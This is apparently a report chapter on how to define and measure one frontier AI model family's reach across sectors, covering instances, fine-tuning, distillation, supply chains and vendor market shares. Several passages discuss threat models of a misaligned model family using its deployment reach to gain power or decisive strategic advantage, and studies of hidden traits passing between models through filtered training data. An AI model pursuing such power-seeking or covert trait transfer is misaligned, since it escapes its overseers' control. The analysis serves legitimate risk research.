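# The cross-sector footprint of a single frontier model family

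## Model families, footprint and strategic advantage

A model family is a group of AI models that share weights, training or direct descent, and that one developer usually sells under one name. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini are the best-known families. Their strongest members are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. One family can be used in very different settings at once. For example, a programmer at a bank might ask a coding assistant to repair a payment routine while a civil servant uses a document tool to summarise letters and an engineer at an electricity grid operator types a fault code into a support program. These three products could come from different vendors and look nothing alike, yet all send their requests to the same model.

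Each of these organisations could, with some effort, work out how much it relies on that model, but none can see how much the other two do. The family's combined reach matters because an ordinary fault in the model could appear in all three places. The larger worry is that if the model had goals nobody intended, it would already be in use in the bank, the ministry and the control room.

### One set of weights, many copies

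An AI model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a question or a file of code, and computes an output. Most of what it can do depends on its weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts repeatedly and that then stay fixed while people use the model. A product contains more than the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model GPT-5 from the system ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. The bank's assistant, the ministry's tool and the grid operator's program are systems in this sense, all built on the same model. They reach it through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to a model and receive its answers. The weights normally stay on computers run by the developer or a cloud company,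 and the customer receives only the answers.

One model can serve several sectors at once because its weights are a file, and whoever holds the file can load it onto as many machines as they can pay for. Bostrom (2014) estimated in *Superintelligence* that, in the short term, doubling spending buys about twice as many computers, which can run twice as many copies.

People call each running copy an instance, but the word has two meanings. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a paper on which part of an AI system could count as a mind, distinguishes a physical instance (a chip running the model at a given time) from a virtual instance (the model as it takes part in one conversation). The two don't correspond one to one, because one chip can process many conversations at once, and a single conversation can take one step on a server in New York and the next in Texas. So the bank's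 request and the ministry's may pass through the same chip in the same second. The virtual instance, meaning one conversation or one job, is the useful unit for counting work.

Each job has its own working memory, which keeps it separate from the others. As Beckmann and Butlin explain, the model applies the same weights once for every token (a word or piece of a word), and for each token it stores intermediate results that later steps look up. Each conversation has its own store, which grows as the conversation continues. The instance at the bank therefore has the bank's code in its store and nothing about the ministry's letters, even though both instances use the same weights. Neither has any information about what the other is doing unless somebody connects them through a shared file or a message channel.

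The copies also end separately. If the grid operator closes its session, the bank's and the ministry's continue. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), a study of what models identify with, concludes that if a model identifies with its weights, its self can have several instances at once, and ending one need not end the whole self.

Copies of a model may amount to one actor or to many. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) illustrate the problem in *How to Count AIs* with a story set in 2030. A household assistant creates seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection and calls in models from other companies. Some months later the FBI arrives, because the home network had begun to use a defence contractor's network. The assistant and its copies could be counted as one agent, eighteen, or some number in between. They argue that neither the model nor the instance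 is a reliable unit for counting, since a cluster of copies may share a goal or work at cross purposes. Measuring how much work passes through one model family doesn't require resolving this, but any conclusion about what the family could do with its reach does, because copies that share a goal could act together in ways that copies with separate goals would not.

Shared weights don't guarantee the same service, either. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how the company serves Claude through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI, on three kinds of chip, and aims for equally good answers everywhere. In August 2025 an error began to send some requests for one Claude model to servers with the wrong configuration. In the worst hour it affected 16% of that model's requests. The misrouted share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004%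 on Google's. Because the fault was in the software around the model, a customer's exposure depended heavily on how they accessed it, whereas a fault in the weights would be present on every platform.

An agent is an AI system that uses tools and takes actions in pursuit of a goal with little or no human oversight. In practice, software runs the model in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as running a test, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. The bank could set up its coding assistant to suggest changes for a programmer to accept, or to edit the files, run the tests and release the new code by itself. Both setups would use the same weights and differ only in their permissions.

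### Total adoption, footprint and acting footprint

People often confuse three quantities when they discuss how far AI has spread. *Total adoption* is the share of work, or of organisations, in a sector that uses any AI model. A model family's *footprint* is the share of work across sectors that uses that family, directly or inside other products. Its *acting footprint* is the part of the footprint in which the model can act without a person approving each step.

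An invented example shows how much they can differ. Suppose the bank, the ministry and the grid operator are the entire economy, and each does 1,000 tasks a day. Two families, A and B, do most of the AI work, and a few smaller suppliers do the rest.

| Tasks per day | Bank | Ministry | Grid operator | Whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI model | 700 | 400 | 100 | 1,200 (40%) |
| Family A | 300 | 200 | 100 | 600 (20%) |
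| Family A, no approval | 80 | 0 | 10 | 90 (3%) |
| Family B | 260 | 100 | 0 | 360 (12%) |
| Family B, no approval | 240 | 0 | 0 | 240 (8%) |

Total adoption is 40% measured by share of work but 100% measured by share of organisations, since all three use AI for something. Two accurate surveys of this economy could therefore report different numbers. Family A has the larger footprint, at 20% against 12% for Family B, but Family B has the larger acting footprint because the bank lets B's coding agent release changes by itself, while the ministry's staff read every summary before passing it on.

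Total adoption and footprint can also change independently. If the bank hands all of B's work to A, along with the permissions, total adoption stays at 40% while A's footprint rises to almost 29% and its acting footprint to 11%. If the smaller suppliers instead double their business by taking on tasks no AI did before, total adoption rises to 48% and neither A nor B gains anything.

A model family's footprint includes its use inside other products. *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2023), which discusses the "social footprint" of AI models, maps datasets, models and applications, with a link wherever one depends on another. One chain runs from OpenAI's GPT-4 API to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, and from there to Microsoft Word. A ministry that thinks it is buying a word processor may therefore be an indirect customer of a GPT model. The map also groups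 closely related models, such as the different sizes of GPT-3, at a single point. This is a rough first version of treating a family as one thing, though deciding where a family's boundary should lie is harder. The links show which products depend on others, but measuring a footprint also requires knowing how much work passes through each link.

Among other simplifications, the example treats all tasks as equal, though ten unapproved actions at a grid operator could matter more than 240 at a bank. Bengio and colleagues identify three features of a system's working environment that affect the risk of losing control of it: criticality (how important the surrounding processes are), access (the channels through which the system can affect the world), and permissions (the actions it has authority to take). The acting footprint mostly measures permissions. It does not measure criticality, which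 has to be added separately.

Approval is also hard to measure. In a "human in the loop" arrangement, a person reviews and approves an action before it happens, but people tend to trust automated systems without enough scrutiny, a habit known as automation bias. If the ministry's staff click "approve" on two hundred summaries before lunch, the zero in their column is only nominal. One task can also pass through two families, as in the example of the slow internet connection, where models from several companies worked on the same job. The footprints of all families can then add up to more than total adoption.

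### Misalignment and decisive strategic advantage

A misaligned system is an AI that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. This can happen by accident when developers reward a stand-in for what they want. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human judges that they were right, but no more likely to be right. It can also happen when the training data fit more than one goal. In another experiment they describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. An error like this is stored in the model's weights, so every copy has it, although copies that meet different situations may not all show it.

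Bostrom's *decisive strategic advantage* is the most demanding standard in the literature for how much a misaligned system could achieve. He defines the term as "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", where "it" refers to a project to build machine intelligence. The AI itself may be the frontrunner. A project that used such an advantage to suppress its competitors could form what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

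A decisive strategic advantage is a very high bar. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry, adds that the bar depends on the circumstances, since a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry also suggests that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, because the winner may also have to be safe from later attacks. A system could therefore destroy civilisation and itself without ever holding a decisive strategic advantage. Smaller advantages deserve attention too, and a model family's reach could plausibly add to them long before world domination became a realistic possibility.

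Bostrom's first analysis of whether one project could gain a decisive advantage depends mainly on the speed of the "takeoff", the passage from human-level to strongly superhuman intelligence. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly complete it before a second one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably advance together and none will get far enough ahead. In a fast takeoff, a system that had never left the laboratory could gain a decisive advantage, and the number of banks using it beforehand would hardly matter.

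Starting access looks more important if the process is slower or the lead smaller. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) describes ways a misaligned system might gain power, and several depend on where it starts. How much money it could get depends on its starting position, its capabilities and the competition it faces. It could control automated infrastructure more easily than infrastructure that needs human labour. Copies of one system may be able to coordinate and share information much better than groups of people can. A family with a large acting footprint would start with some of these advantages, because it would already have running copies, working passwords, and permission to change things in places where an outsider would first have to break in.

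Several factors may limit the strategic advantage of a widely deployed model family. Customers grant access for particular jobs, can revoke it, and can keep logs. The copies don't share a memory, and each deployment is another chance for people to detect misbehavior. Carlsmith himself warns that the step from seeking power to getting and keeping it is "non-trivial", and that success depends on the opposition as well as on the system's own abilities.

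Access is practical to study because people can observe it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) bases its advice to policymakers on deployment context, permissions and affordances (roughly, what a system's position lets it do), because they can act on these today while a model's capabilities and tendencies remain uncertain. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, apply similar thinking to states worn down by long wars. Such a state might put AI into intelligence and decision-making posts because it is short of people, and so give a misaligned system more information, power and autonomy than it would otherwise have had. They count this among the most speculative parts of their work, and add that the effect could shrink or even reverse where AI supports officials instead of replacing them. This distinction between supporting and replacing officials is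 close to the one between a footprint and an acting footprint.

This raises the questions of how large one family's combined reach is, including the work it does inside other companies' products, and whether that reach is the right quantity to measure. Imagine two economies in which AI does 40% of the work. In the first, a single family does all of it, and in the second, ten unrelated families do 4% each. If footprint determines how much advantage a misaligned system would have, the first economy is in more danger, and spreading the work among more suppliers would help. But misaligned systems from different families might cooperate against people, a possibility that Carlsmith raises, or people in both economies might have equally forgotten how to do the work themselves. Total adoption would then be a better measure of the danger, and splitting the same 40% among ten suppliers would make people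 very little safer.

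## What counts as one family and how it reaches its users

AI models from different suppliers are often related, because developers copy and retrain each other's published weights and train new models on the answers of old ones. Ten suppliers that each do 4% of an economy's work therefore count as ten separate families only if their models are unrelated. The boundary of a family is partly a choice, and the family's measured footprint depends on that choice.

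### Where a family could end

The narrowest definition of a family includes only copies with identical weights, which share their built-in faults even though the service around them can vary. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run them. In requests from the last quarter of 2025, the same named model differed between hosts in speed, the length of text it accepted and how it reported errors. They separate claims about a checkpoint (one exact set of weights), a variant (a named version, such as a dated release) and a family of related variants. They do not claim that every host runs the same checkpoint, because a host can compress or alter a model and keep its name. Treating two hosted copies as identical therefore depends partly on trusting the name.

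A slightly wider boundary adds fine-tuned versions. To fine-tune a model, a developer starts from its weights and continues training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, such as a bank's own code. A common cheap method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights alone and learns a correction to add to them. In the notation of Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, each grid of weights W₀ becomes

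W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where B and A are two thin grids, r (the rank) is their width, and α sets the strength of the correction. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds almost 17 million numbers, while a correction of rank 8 holds about 65,000. The new version keeps all the original numbers and adds a small adjustment.

A fine-tuned model can still behave very differently from the original. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code became broadly misaligned. So although a fine-tuned version inherits nearly everything in the original's weights, the original's good behaviour and safety test results may not carry over.

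Families of fine-tuned models can be very large. In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) started from 3,859 applications on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and found 2,975 models that those applications use directly. They then automatically followed the "fine-tuned from" links on the models' pages to their ancestors and descendants. This brought the total to 109,211 models, of which 98,436 (90.1%) trace back to 161 root models. Most chains are one or two steps long, but the longest has 40.

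That figure counts a version that its maker tried once and abandoned the same as a popular one. The links between models also rely on what uploaders wrote, so a model whose uploader left out its parent looks like a root. The study can't cover the main Claude, GPT and Gemini models, because their developers keep the weights private. It does show that a very large number of models can descend from a few ancestors.

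When a family is measured by use instead of by number of models, downloads of an adapted model can be credited either to the developer who adapted it or to the maker of the base model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, considers both choices valid and uses the second, which it calls "Recursive Model Attribution", for some of its analyses. The choice matters because intermediaries now compress, fine-tune and repackage other people's models. Among models created in the year to August 2025, the repackaging account lmstudio-community had 16.4% of downloads, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's own account.

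Successive releases under one brand are harder to judge. If a developer trains a new release from scratch, it may share no weights with the old one, and a fault in the old weights need not return. The two releases may still share training data, methods, tests and staff, and the developer may have trained the new model on text from the old one. Outsiders often can't tell which of these apply. Customers also don't all switch to a new release at once, so several sets of weights may be in use under one brand at the same time. Li and colleagues found that people were still using Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B after later Qwen releases, and that newer DeepSeek versions had not fully replaced DeepSeek-V3 and R1.

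The widest boundary also includes models that other developers have distilled from the family. Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The student has its own weights and may have a different internal design, so it can learn from the teacher only through those outputs. Developers usually distill a model to transfer its skills and style, and the student does learn these. Many papers have studied whether it also learns things its developer didn't want, and their findings often conflict.

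### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the central finding, subliminal learning, in 2025. As Nief and colleagues describe the experiment, researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue some lists of numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. Although the student is never told about cats, it answers "cat" when asked for its favourite animal far more often than it did before fine-tuning. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several GPT models and in a Qwen model.

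According to Feng and colleagues, Cloud's team concluded that this transfer through numbers requires the teacher and student to share a base model, meaning the same weights before either was adapted. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the theory. Training the teacher to favour cats moves its weights slightly in some direction. If the student starts from the same weights, training it to imitate the teacher's outputs moves its weights in a similar direction, even when the outputs are about something else. If the student starts from different weights, there is no particular reason for training on the same numbers to make it favour cats.

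If this held strictly, families would have a natural boundary, because hidden traits would spread only within them. Some later experiments fit this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank et al., 2026) found that three animal preferences did not transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, an open model from another developer. After training on numbers generated by a Qwen teacher that loved cats, OLMo chose cats 1.7% of the time, against 1.5% before. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a Qwen model to count letters, then trained students on its answers to ordinary instructions. In the best setup, a student built on the same Qwen model gained 32.5 percentage points in letter counting and reached 59.8%. A student from the Nemotron family scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

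Other results suggest that the boundary between model families is more permeable. Tang and colleagues used small open models from the Pythia and OLMo families, which let them vary one shared property at a time. They counted the students that showed a stronger preference for the teacher's preferred animal than every control student did, and measured the difference.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those |
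|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo (different designs) | 14% | 2.5 points |

So transfer doesn't require a shared base, but sharing one made a very large difference in this test. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also tended to follow long training that damaged the student's language ability, which a commercial developer would presumably notice.

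In another of their tests, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token as well as its text, and the advantage of a shared base largely disappeared. Developers can easily train this way with their own models or open ones. A company that buys answers through another company's API mostly gets text, so distillation between companies probably uses this weaker channel.

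But text can carry more than lists of numbers. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), researchers told a Qwen model that it was GPT, removed all the identity names from its answers, and trained a model from Google's Gemma family on 100,000 of the filtered answers. The Gemma model then ranked GPT first when asked what it was. The other four identities they tried also transferred. Feng and colleagues suspect that some results of this kind come from faint traces of meaning in the text, which careful readers can often find. They also report weak transfer between different base models in their number experiments.

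Researchers also disagree about whether subliminal learning matters outside a narrow laboratory setup. Nief and colleagues call it an artefact of LoRA, because in their tests it vanished when they retrained all of a model's weights. It also faded when the student's standing instructions differed between training and testing. Five months later, Feng and colleagues found a similar contrast but interpreted it differently. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a fully retrained student named cats 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with a rank-1 correction. But full retraining did transfer the preference when they supplied far more data. This makes the effect harder to dismiss, since commercial developers have plenty of data.

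A trait can also reach models that were not trained directly on the original teacher's output. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen model a preference for owls and then trained a chain of ten students, each on number lists generated by the model before it. Every student began as a fresh copy of the same base model, so the preference could pass only through the lists. The teachers mentioned owls in every test answer, the first students in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%. The untouched base model never did. These chains were favourable cases, since the researchers chose two of the three teachers for producing plenty of usable lists. More worryingly, when the researchers removed the standing instructions that the models had seen in training, the tenth students stopped mentioning owls entirely, but their internal activity still showed the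 shift, which a test of behaviour alone would have missed.

Almost all of this concerns favourite animals in fairly small models, and the results may differ for a goal that someone would want to hide. The evidence on weaknesses is closer to a practical concern. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) compared groups of language models before and after training on text from a common teacher, either DeepSeek-R1 or Claude Opus 4.6. After training, the models in each group had more weaknesses in common. In the group they followed most closely, this overlap grew faster than the individual models' vulnerability, so testing each model separately would have understated the change. A before-and-after comparison can't fully separate the teacher's own flaws from the effect of training every model on the same text,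 and it doesn't show whether related models also make the same mistakes in everyday use.

### One request, from the office to the model

Family trees are of limited use to someone who can't tell which model they are using. This could happen to the invented civil servant from the earlier example, who still has letters to summarise.

1. She opens a letter in the ministry's records program and clicks "Summarise". The program sends the letter to its vendor. Her screen shows the vendor's logo and the words "AI summary".
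2. The vendor runs no AI of its own. It forwards the letter to a subcontractor that processes documents for many software firms and charges by the page.
3. The subcontractor's software adds instructions, such as "keep all dates", and picks a model. Short letters go to a cheap open model and long ones to Family A. Hers is long, so the software sends it to a cloud reseller under the alias "long-docs", which lets engineers switch models later without rewriting anything.
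4. The reseller's system looks up the alias, finds a particular release of Family A, and runs the request on a machine that holds those weights. The reseller bills the subcontractor.
5. The summary travels back the same way. Each firm passes on only what its customer needs, and the civil servant gets five lines of text.

The model's name goes no further than the subcontractor's settings and invoices, since the vendor is billed for pages and the ministry for software.

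| Who | Knows it is a ministry's letter | Knows the model |
|---|---|---|
| Civil servant | Yes | No |
| Software vendor | Yes | Only if the subcontractor tells it |
| Subcontractor | Perhaps, from the text | Yes |
| Cloud reseller | No | Yes |
| Family A's developer | No | Yes, but perhaps only as part of the reseller's total |

Measuring a footprint across sectors requires both columns, and most of these parties have only one. If a survey asks the civil servant which AI models she uses, she may name the records program or answer "none", and "none" would also make the survey understate total adoption. If it asks the ministry's head of IT, it gets the vendor's name. If researchers start with the companies that pay for Family A, they find the subcontractor and count a government letter under the software industry. Even the civil servant couldn't give a single correct answer, because a short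 letter that afternoon would go to a different model.

Real companies have links like these. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) cites IBM, which rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which reached OpenAI's models through a licence for Microsoft's Azure cloud. Outside help is also normal for companies that adapt models. In a survey by the American investment firm Menlo Ventures, 10% of AI developers did further training on existing models, and 91% of those relied on an outside partner, according to a Chinese news report (观察者网, *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI*, 2026). There appears to be no public count of how many requests take a route as long as the civil servant's.

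### Building and reading a dependency graph

A dependency graph, such as Ecosystem Graphs, records these routes as points joined by arrows from supplier to user. Ma and colleagues use models as the points, which produces a family tree, while Cen and colleagues use organisations to map who deals with whom.

The researchers began with 36 model developers. For every month from November 2022 to October 2026, their software searched Google for news of each developer's partnerships, deals and investments, which gave more than 13,000 documents. A language model read each document twice and listed the relationships it described, with a supporting quotation, a type (such as investment or supply) and a direction. The researchers then merged different names for the same organisation, dropped organisations that rarely appeared, and counted each relationship at most once a month. The resulting dataset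 has 4,520 actors and 37,472 links. When they checked 50 extracted relationships by hand, 45 were right on every point, four had sources they could no longer check, and one had the wrong status.

Following only the supply arrows in the graph for up to two steps from each developer reaches 1,019 organisations for Google, 924 for Anthropic and 852 for OpenAI. These counts don't measure the reach of Gemini, Claude and GPT, because the arrows cover computing equipment and cloud services as well as models. NVIDIA, which mostly sells chips, has a count of 1,017. Two consecutive arrows may also represent different products. Microsoft gets models from OpenAI and sells data storage among many other things, so a customer that buys only the storage is still two steps downstream of OpenAI. For ByteDance, the description attached to the arrow resolves the ambiguity by mentioning both the models and the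 licence, but somebody has to read it.

The weight of a link is also easy to misread. It reflects how many separate months' documents report a relationship, and doesn't measure money or traffic. Microsoft and OpenAI have links in all 48 months, while a little-publicized contract that handles millions of requests a day might have one, or none. If the weights showed shares of work, one could find a family's total share by multiplying the weights along each route to it and adding the results. Suppose the records vendor sends 70% of its summaries to the subcontractor and the other 30% straight to Family B, and the subcontractor sends half of what it gets to Family A. Then A writes 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% of the summaries and B writes 30%. As far as the published work shows, no public graph has such shares for real firms on a large scale.

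Researchers can also use a graph to measure concentration. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all market shares in percent. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100²), and ten equal suppliers score 1,000 (10 × 10²). Cen and colleagues write shares as fractions, so their maximum is 1. For relationships that concern AI models, they get an HHI of 0.036, or 360 on the usual scale, which is about what 28 equal actors would produce. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one actor has everything, is 0.873, and the top tenth of actors hold 84.6% of the relationships.

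An HHI of 360 is low and a Gini coefficient of 0.873 is high, but the two are compatible. The HHI depends mainly on the few largest shares, while the Gini coefficient also reflects the rest of the 1,204 companies in this part of the graph, most of which have very few links. Many of those companies are customers, so neither number describes market share in the ordinary sense. Cen and colleagues expect that shares of revenue would show more concentration. They also conclude that concentration has been rising. The Gini coefficient and the top tenth's share did rise over the period, but so did the number of actors with equal shares that would give the same HHI, which points towards less concentration.

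The biggest limit is coverage. The documents are public and mostly in English, the searches ran from San Francisco, and private deals are missing. About 80% of the monthly relationships rest on a single document, which may be a press release from a company with an interest in making the partnership sound important. Coverage is best near the 36 developers and thinner downstream, among ministries and grid operators. The map also treats Google as one point, although Google both makes Gemini and runs a cloud that serves other developers' models. An arrow from Google to a bank could therefore mean Gemini, Claude or no model at all.

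### Cursor, one brand with several lineages

A product's name may not reveal which model family it belongs to. In March 2026 the company behind Cursor, a popular coding assistant, released Composer 2 as its own coding model. After users noticed references to Kimi in it, the company confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports. Dataconomy quotes a co-founder who called it "a miss" to leave this out of the launch post, and Moonshot, which described the use as part of an authorised partnership with Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models for others. A programmer at a bank who used Composer 2 was therefore using a model built on Kimi, with no obvious way to know.

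Composer 2 started out as Kimi K2.5. An employee of Cursor said that this base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model, and that this was why the final model performed so differently in tests. That is a reasonable explanation of the performance, but it doesn't make Composer 2 one-quarter Kimi, because there is no simple way to tell from a model's weights whose training shaped them. Nobody outside the company can say how much of Kimi's character survived.

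Composer is also only one of the models in Cursor. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) notes that Cursor depends on models from Anthropic and OpenAI while competing with both companies. A survey respondent who answers "Cursor" could be using Claude, GPT, the Kimi-derived Composer, or all three.

The lineage behind Cursor's own models has also been changing. In June, Huxiu's *Cursor发布1.5T参数新模型并推出Origin平台，SpaceX以600亿美元股票完成收购* (2026) reported that Cursor was training its next model from scratch with SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, and would no longer use Kimi as the base. Cursor and SpaceXAI's own coding product, Grok Build, were both to offer the new model, so two brands would share one lineage. The companies planned to release it in July, according to *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (Constantin, 2026). SpaceX completed its purchase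 of Cursor in August. In November, a study by two committees of the US House of Representatives disclosed that Cursor's maker would explore phasing out Chinese open models, according to *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). If it replaces them with the joint models, work will move from Kimi's family to Grok's without programmers changing tools.

### The working definition

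From here on, a model family means all the models that one developer has released under one name and that people still use, plus every fine-tuned version of them, regardless of who made it or what it's called. Composer 2, a fine-tuned Kimi model, therefore belongs to Kimi's family. Copies count wherever they run. Models that other developers have distilled from the family don't count. A Qwen model trained on DeepSeek's answers, for example, belongs to Qwen's family because it has Qwen's weights. But distilled models are still related to the family they were distilled from, and a conclusion about shared faults or goals may have to include them.

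The family includes fine-tuned versions because they inherit so much from the original model. It excludes distilled models because transfer between different base models has mostly been weak in experiments so far, and because outsiders often can't find out which model's answers a developer used. Grouping successive releases is the hardest part of the definition to justify, since two releases may have entirely different weights. The main reasons for counting them together are that one company controls both and that most usage data are reported by brand name.

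The effect on the count can be large. Suppose the bank, the ministry and the grid operator in the invented economy divide their 3,000 daily tasks as follows, with the distilled student models among the smaller suppliers.

| What counts as the family | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| Newest release only, unmodified | 250 (8%) | 300 (10%) |
| Fine-tuned versions of it as well | 400 (13%) | 330 (11%) |
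| Older releases as well (the working definition) | 600 (20%) | 360 (12%) |
| Other developers' distilled students as well | 690 (23%) | 480 (16%) |

B is the larger family under the narrowest boundary. Both families grow under the widest, and the tasks done by a student model that learned from both would count toward each. Published figures usually follow brand names, so they tend to come close to the third row but leave out fine-tuned versions that other companies sell under different names, as Cursor did with Composer 2.

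## Measuring a family's share of AI use

Nobody counts the tasks that pass through a model family, so researchers rely on indirect measures: spending on APIs, the share of firms that pay a vendor, tokens, revenue and users. Nearly all the published figures are by vendor, so Anthropic's share has to stand in for Claude's, OpenAI's for GPT's, and Google's for Gemini's. These figures are also shares of AI use, so estimating a family's footprint requires multiplying its share by the share of work that AI does. The choice of measure changes which vendor ranks first. In 2026 Anthropic leads by money, Meta by users, and DeepSeek by tokens on one widely watched platform.

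### Spending on APIs

The best-known estimates of API spending come from the investment firm Menlo Ventures. Its *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, published in November 2026, gives Anthropic 55% of what companies spend on model APIs, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. A year earlier the shares were 40%, 27% and 21%.

TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025) notes that Menlo has invested in Anthropic over several funding rounds. Menlo's samples have also been small. An earlier edition, *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025), surveyed just over 150 technical leaders at startups and large companies and put Anthropic at 32% and OpenAI at 25%. If each respondent had named one supplier, the margin of error on a 32% share would have been seven or eight points, as large as Anthropic's lead.

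*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, from the rival investor a16z, gives OpenAI about 56% of companies' spending on models, roughly twice Menlo's estimate at the time. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*, a16z surveyed 100 executives at very large companies and is an investor in OpenAI. Each firm's survey therefore put its own investment first. This could happen without either firm cheating, because executives at giant corporations and engineers at startups probably buy different models, so the choice of whom to survey can change the ranking.

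Billing records provide a check that doesn't depend on memory. Ramp, which provides company cards and pays bills for American businesses, also has a product that imports its customers' usage and billing data from AI vendors. In the week ending October 23, 2026, Anthropic received 60.5% of these customers' spending on tokens, OpenAI 35.1% and Google 1.9%. The Anthropic and OpenAI shares are close to Menlo's. Ramp warns that the customers who use this product don't represent all the AI spending it sees.

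A model family's share of spending can change quickly because of prices, even when its share of use changes much less. Between late September and late October, OpenAI's share of token spending in Ramp's data fell by 9 percentage points, but its share of tokens fell by only 3. Most of the difference arose because OpenAI's average price per token dropped 42% while Anthropic's dropped 16%. Someone who looked only at spending would have concluded that a lot of work had moved from GPT to Claude. Single weeks are also noisy. Over October as a whole, Ramp's figures show that spending on OpenAI's tokens grew slightly faster than spending on Anthropic's.

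API spending overstates the use of expensive model families and understates the use of cheap ones. Menlo finds that open-source models have 19% of usage but only 4% of spending, which implies that companies pay less than a fifth as much per unit of use for open models as for closed ones. A company that runs an open model on its own machines may pay no API fee.

Some spending is also hard to measure. Menlo Ventures (2025) left two large items out of its estimate of the whole 2025 market: model serving by cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, and AI features built into existing software. The second would include a "Summarise" button like the one in the ministry's records program. Omissions like these would probably lower the measured shares of GPT and Gemini most, because Microsoft and Google build these models into office software that millions of people already have.

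### The share of firms that pay

Ramp's main index covers more than 85,000 American businesses and counts a firm as a user if it paid for an AI product during the month. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's lead economist (Kharazian, 2026), reports that 56.8% of the firms paid at least one AI vendor in October 2026. Anthropic was paid by 44.8% of the firms, OpenAI by 40.6% and SpaceXAI by 6.3%.

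The three vendors' figures add up to 91.7%, far more than 56.8%, because many firms pay more than one of them. For the two leaders,

pay both = pay Anthropic + pay OpenAI − pay at least one of the two

The share of firms that pay at least one of the two vendors can't be larger than 56.8%, the share that pay for any AI, as long as every firm that pays either vendor is counted in that overall figure. At least 44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8 = 28.6% of the firms therefore pay both, which is half of all the firms that pay for AI.

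The true overlap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's customers is probably higher than the subtraction gives, because some firms pay only a smaller vendor. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) measured the overlap directly for January and found that 16% of firms paid both companies, including 79% of Anthropic's customers. Adding the shares of firms that paid Anthropic (19.5%) and OpenAI (35.9%) that month, then subtracting the share that paid any AI vendor (46.8%), gives only 8.6%. The difference of about 7 points is the share of firms that paid only smaller vendors. If that share was the same in October, about 36% of firms paid both companies.

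Of these businesses, 45% pay Anthropic and 41% pay OpenAI, and the two groups are mostly the same firms. The percentages count paying firms and don't show how each firm divides its work between Claude and GPT, so they don't show how the market is divided. A bank that uses Claude for all its code and GPT for a single newsletter counts once for each.

Ramp's count misses free tools and subscriptions that employees buy with their own money. It may also miss much of Gemini's use, because Gemini often comes with a Google office subscription. That may partly explain why only 4.5% of firms paid Google for AI in January, which looks very low for a company with so many users. Ramp's customers are also not typical American firms. Fortune puts Ramp at about 1.5% of the US market for corporate and small-business cards.

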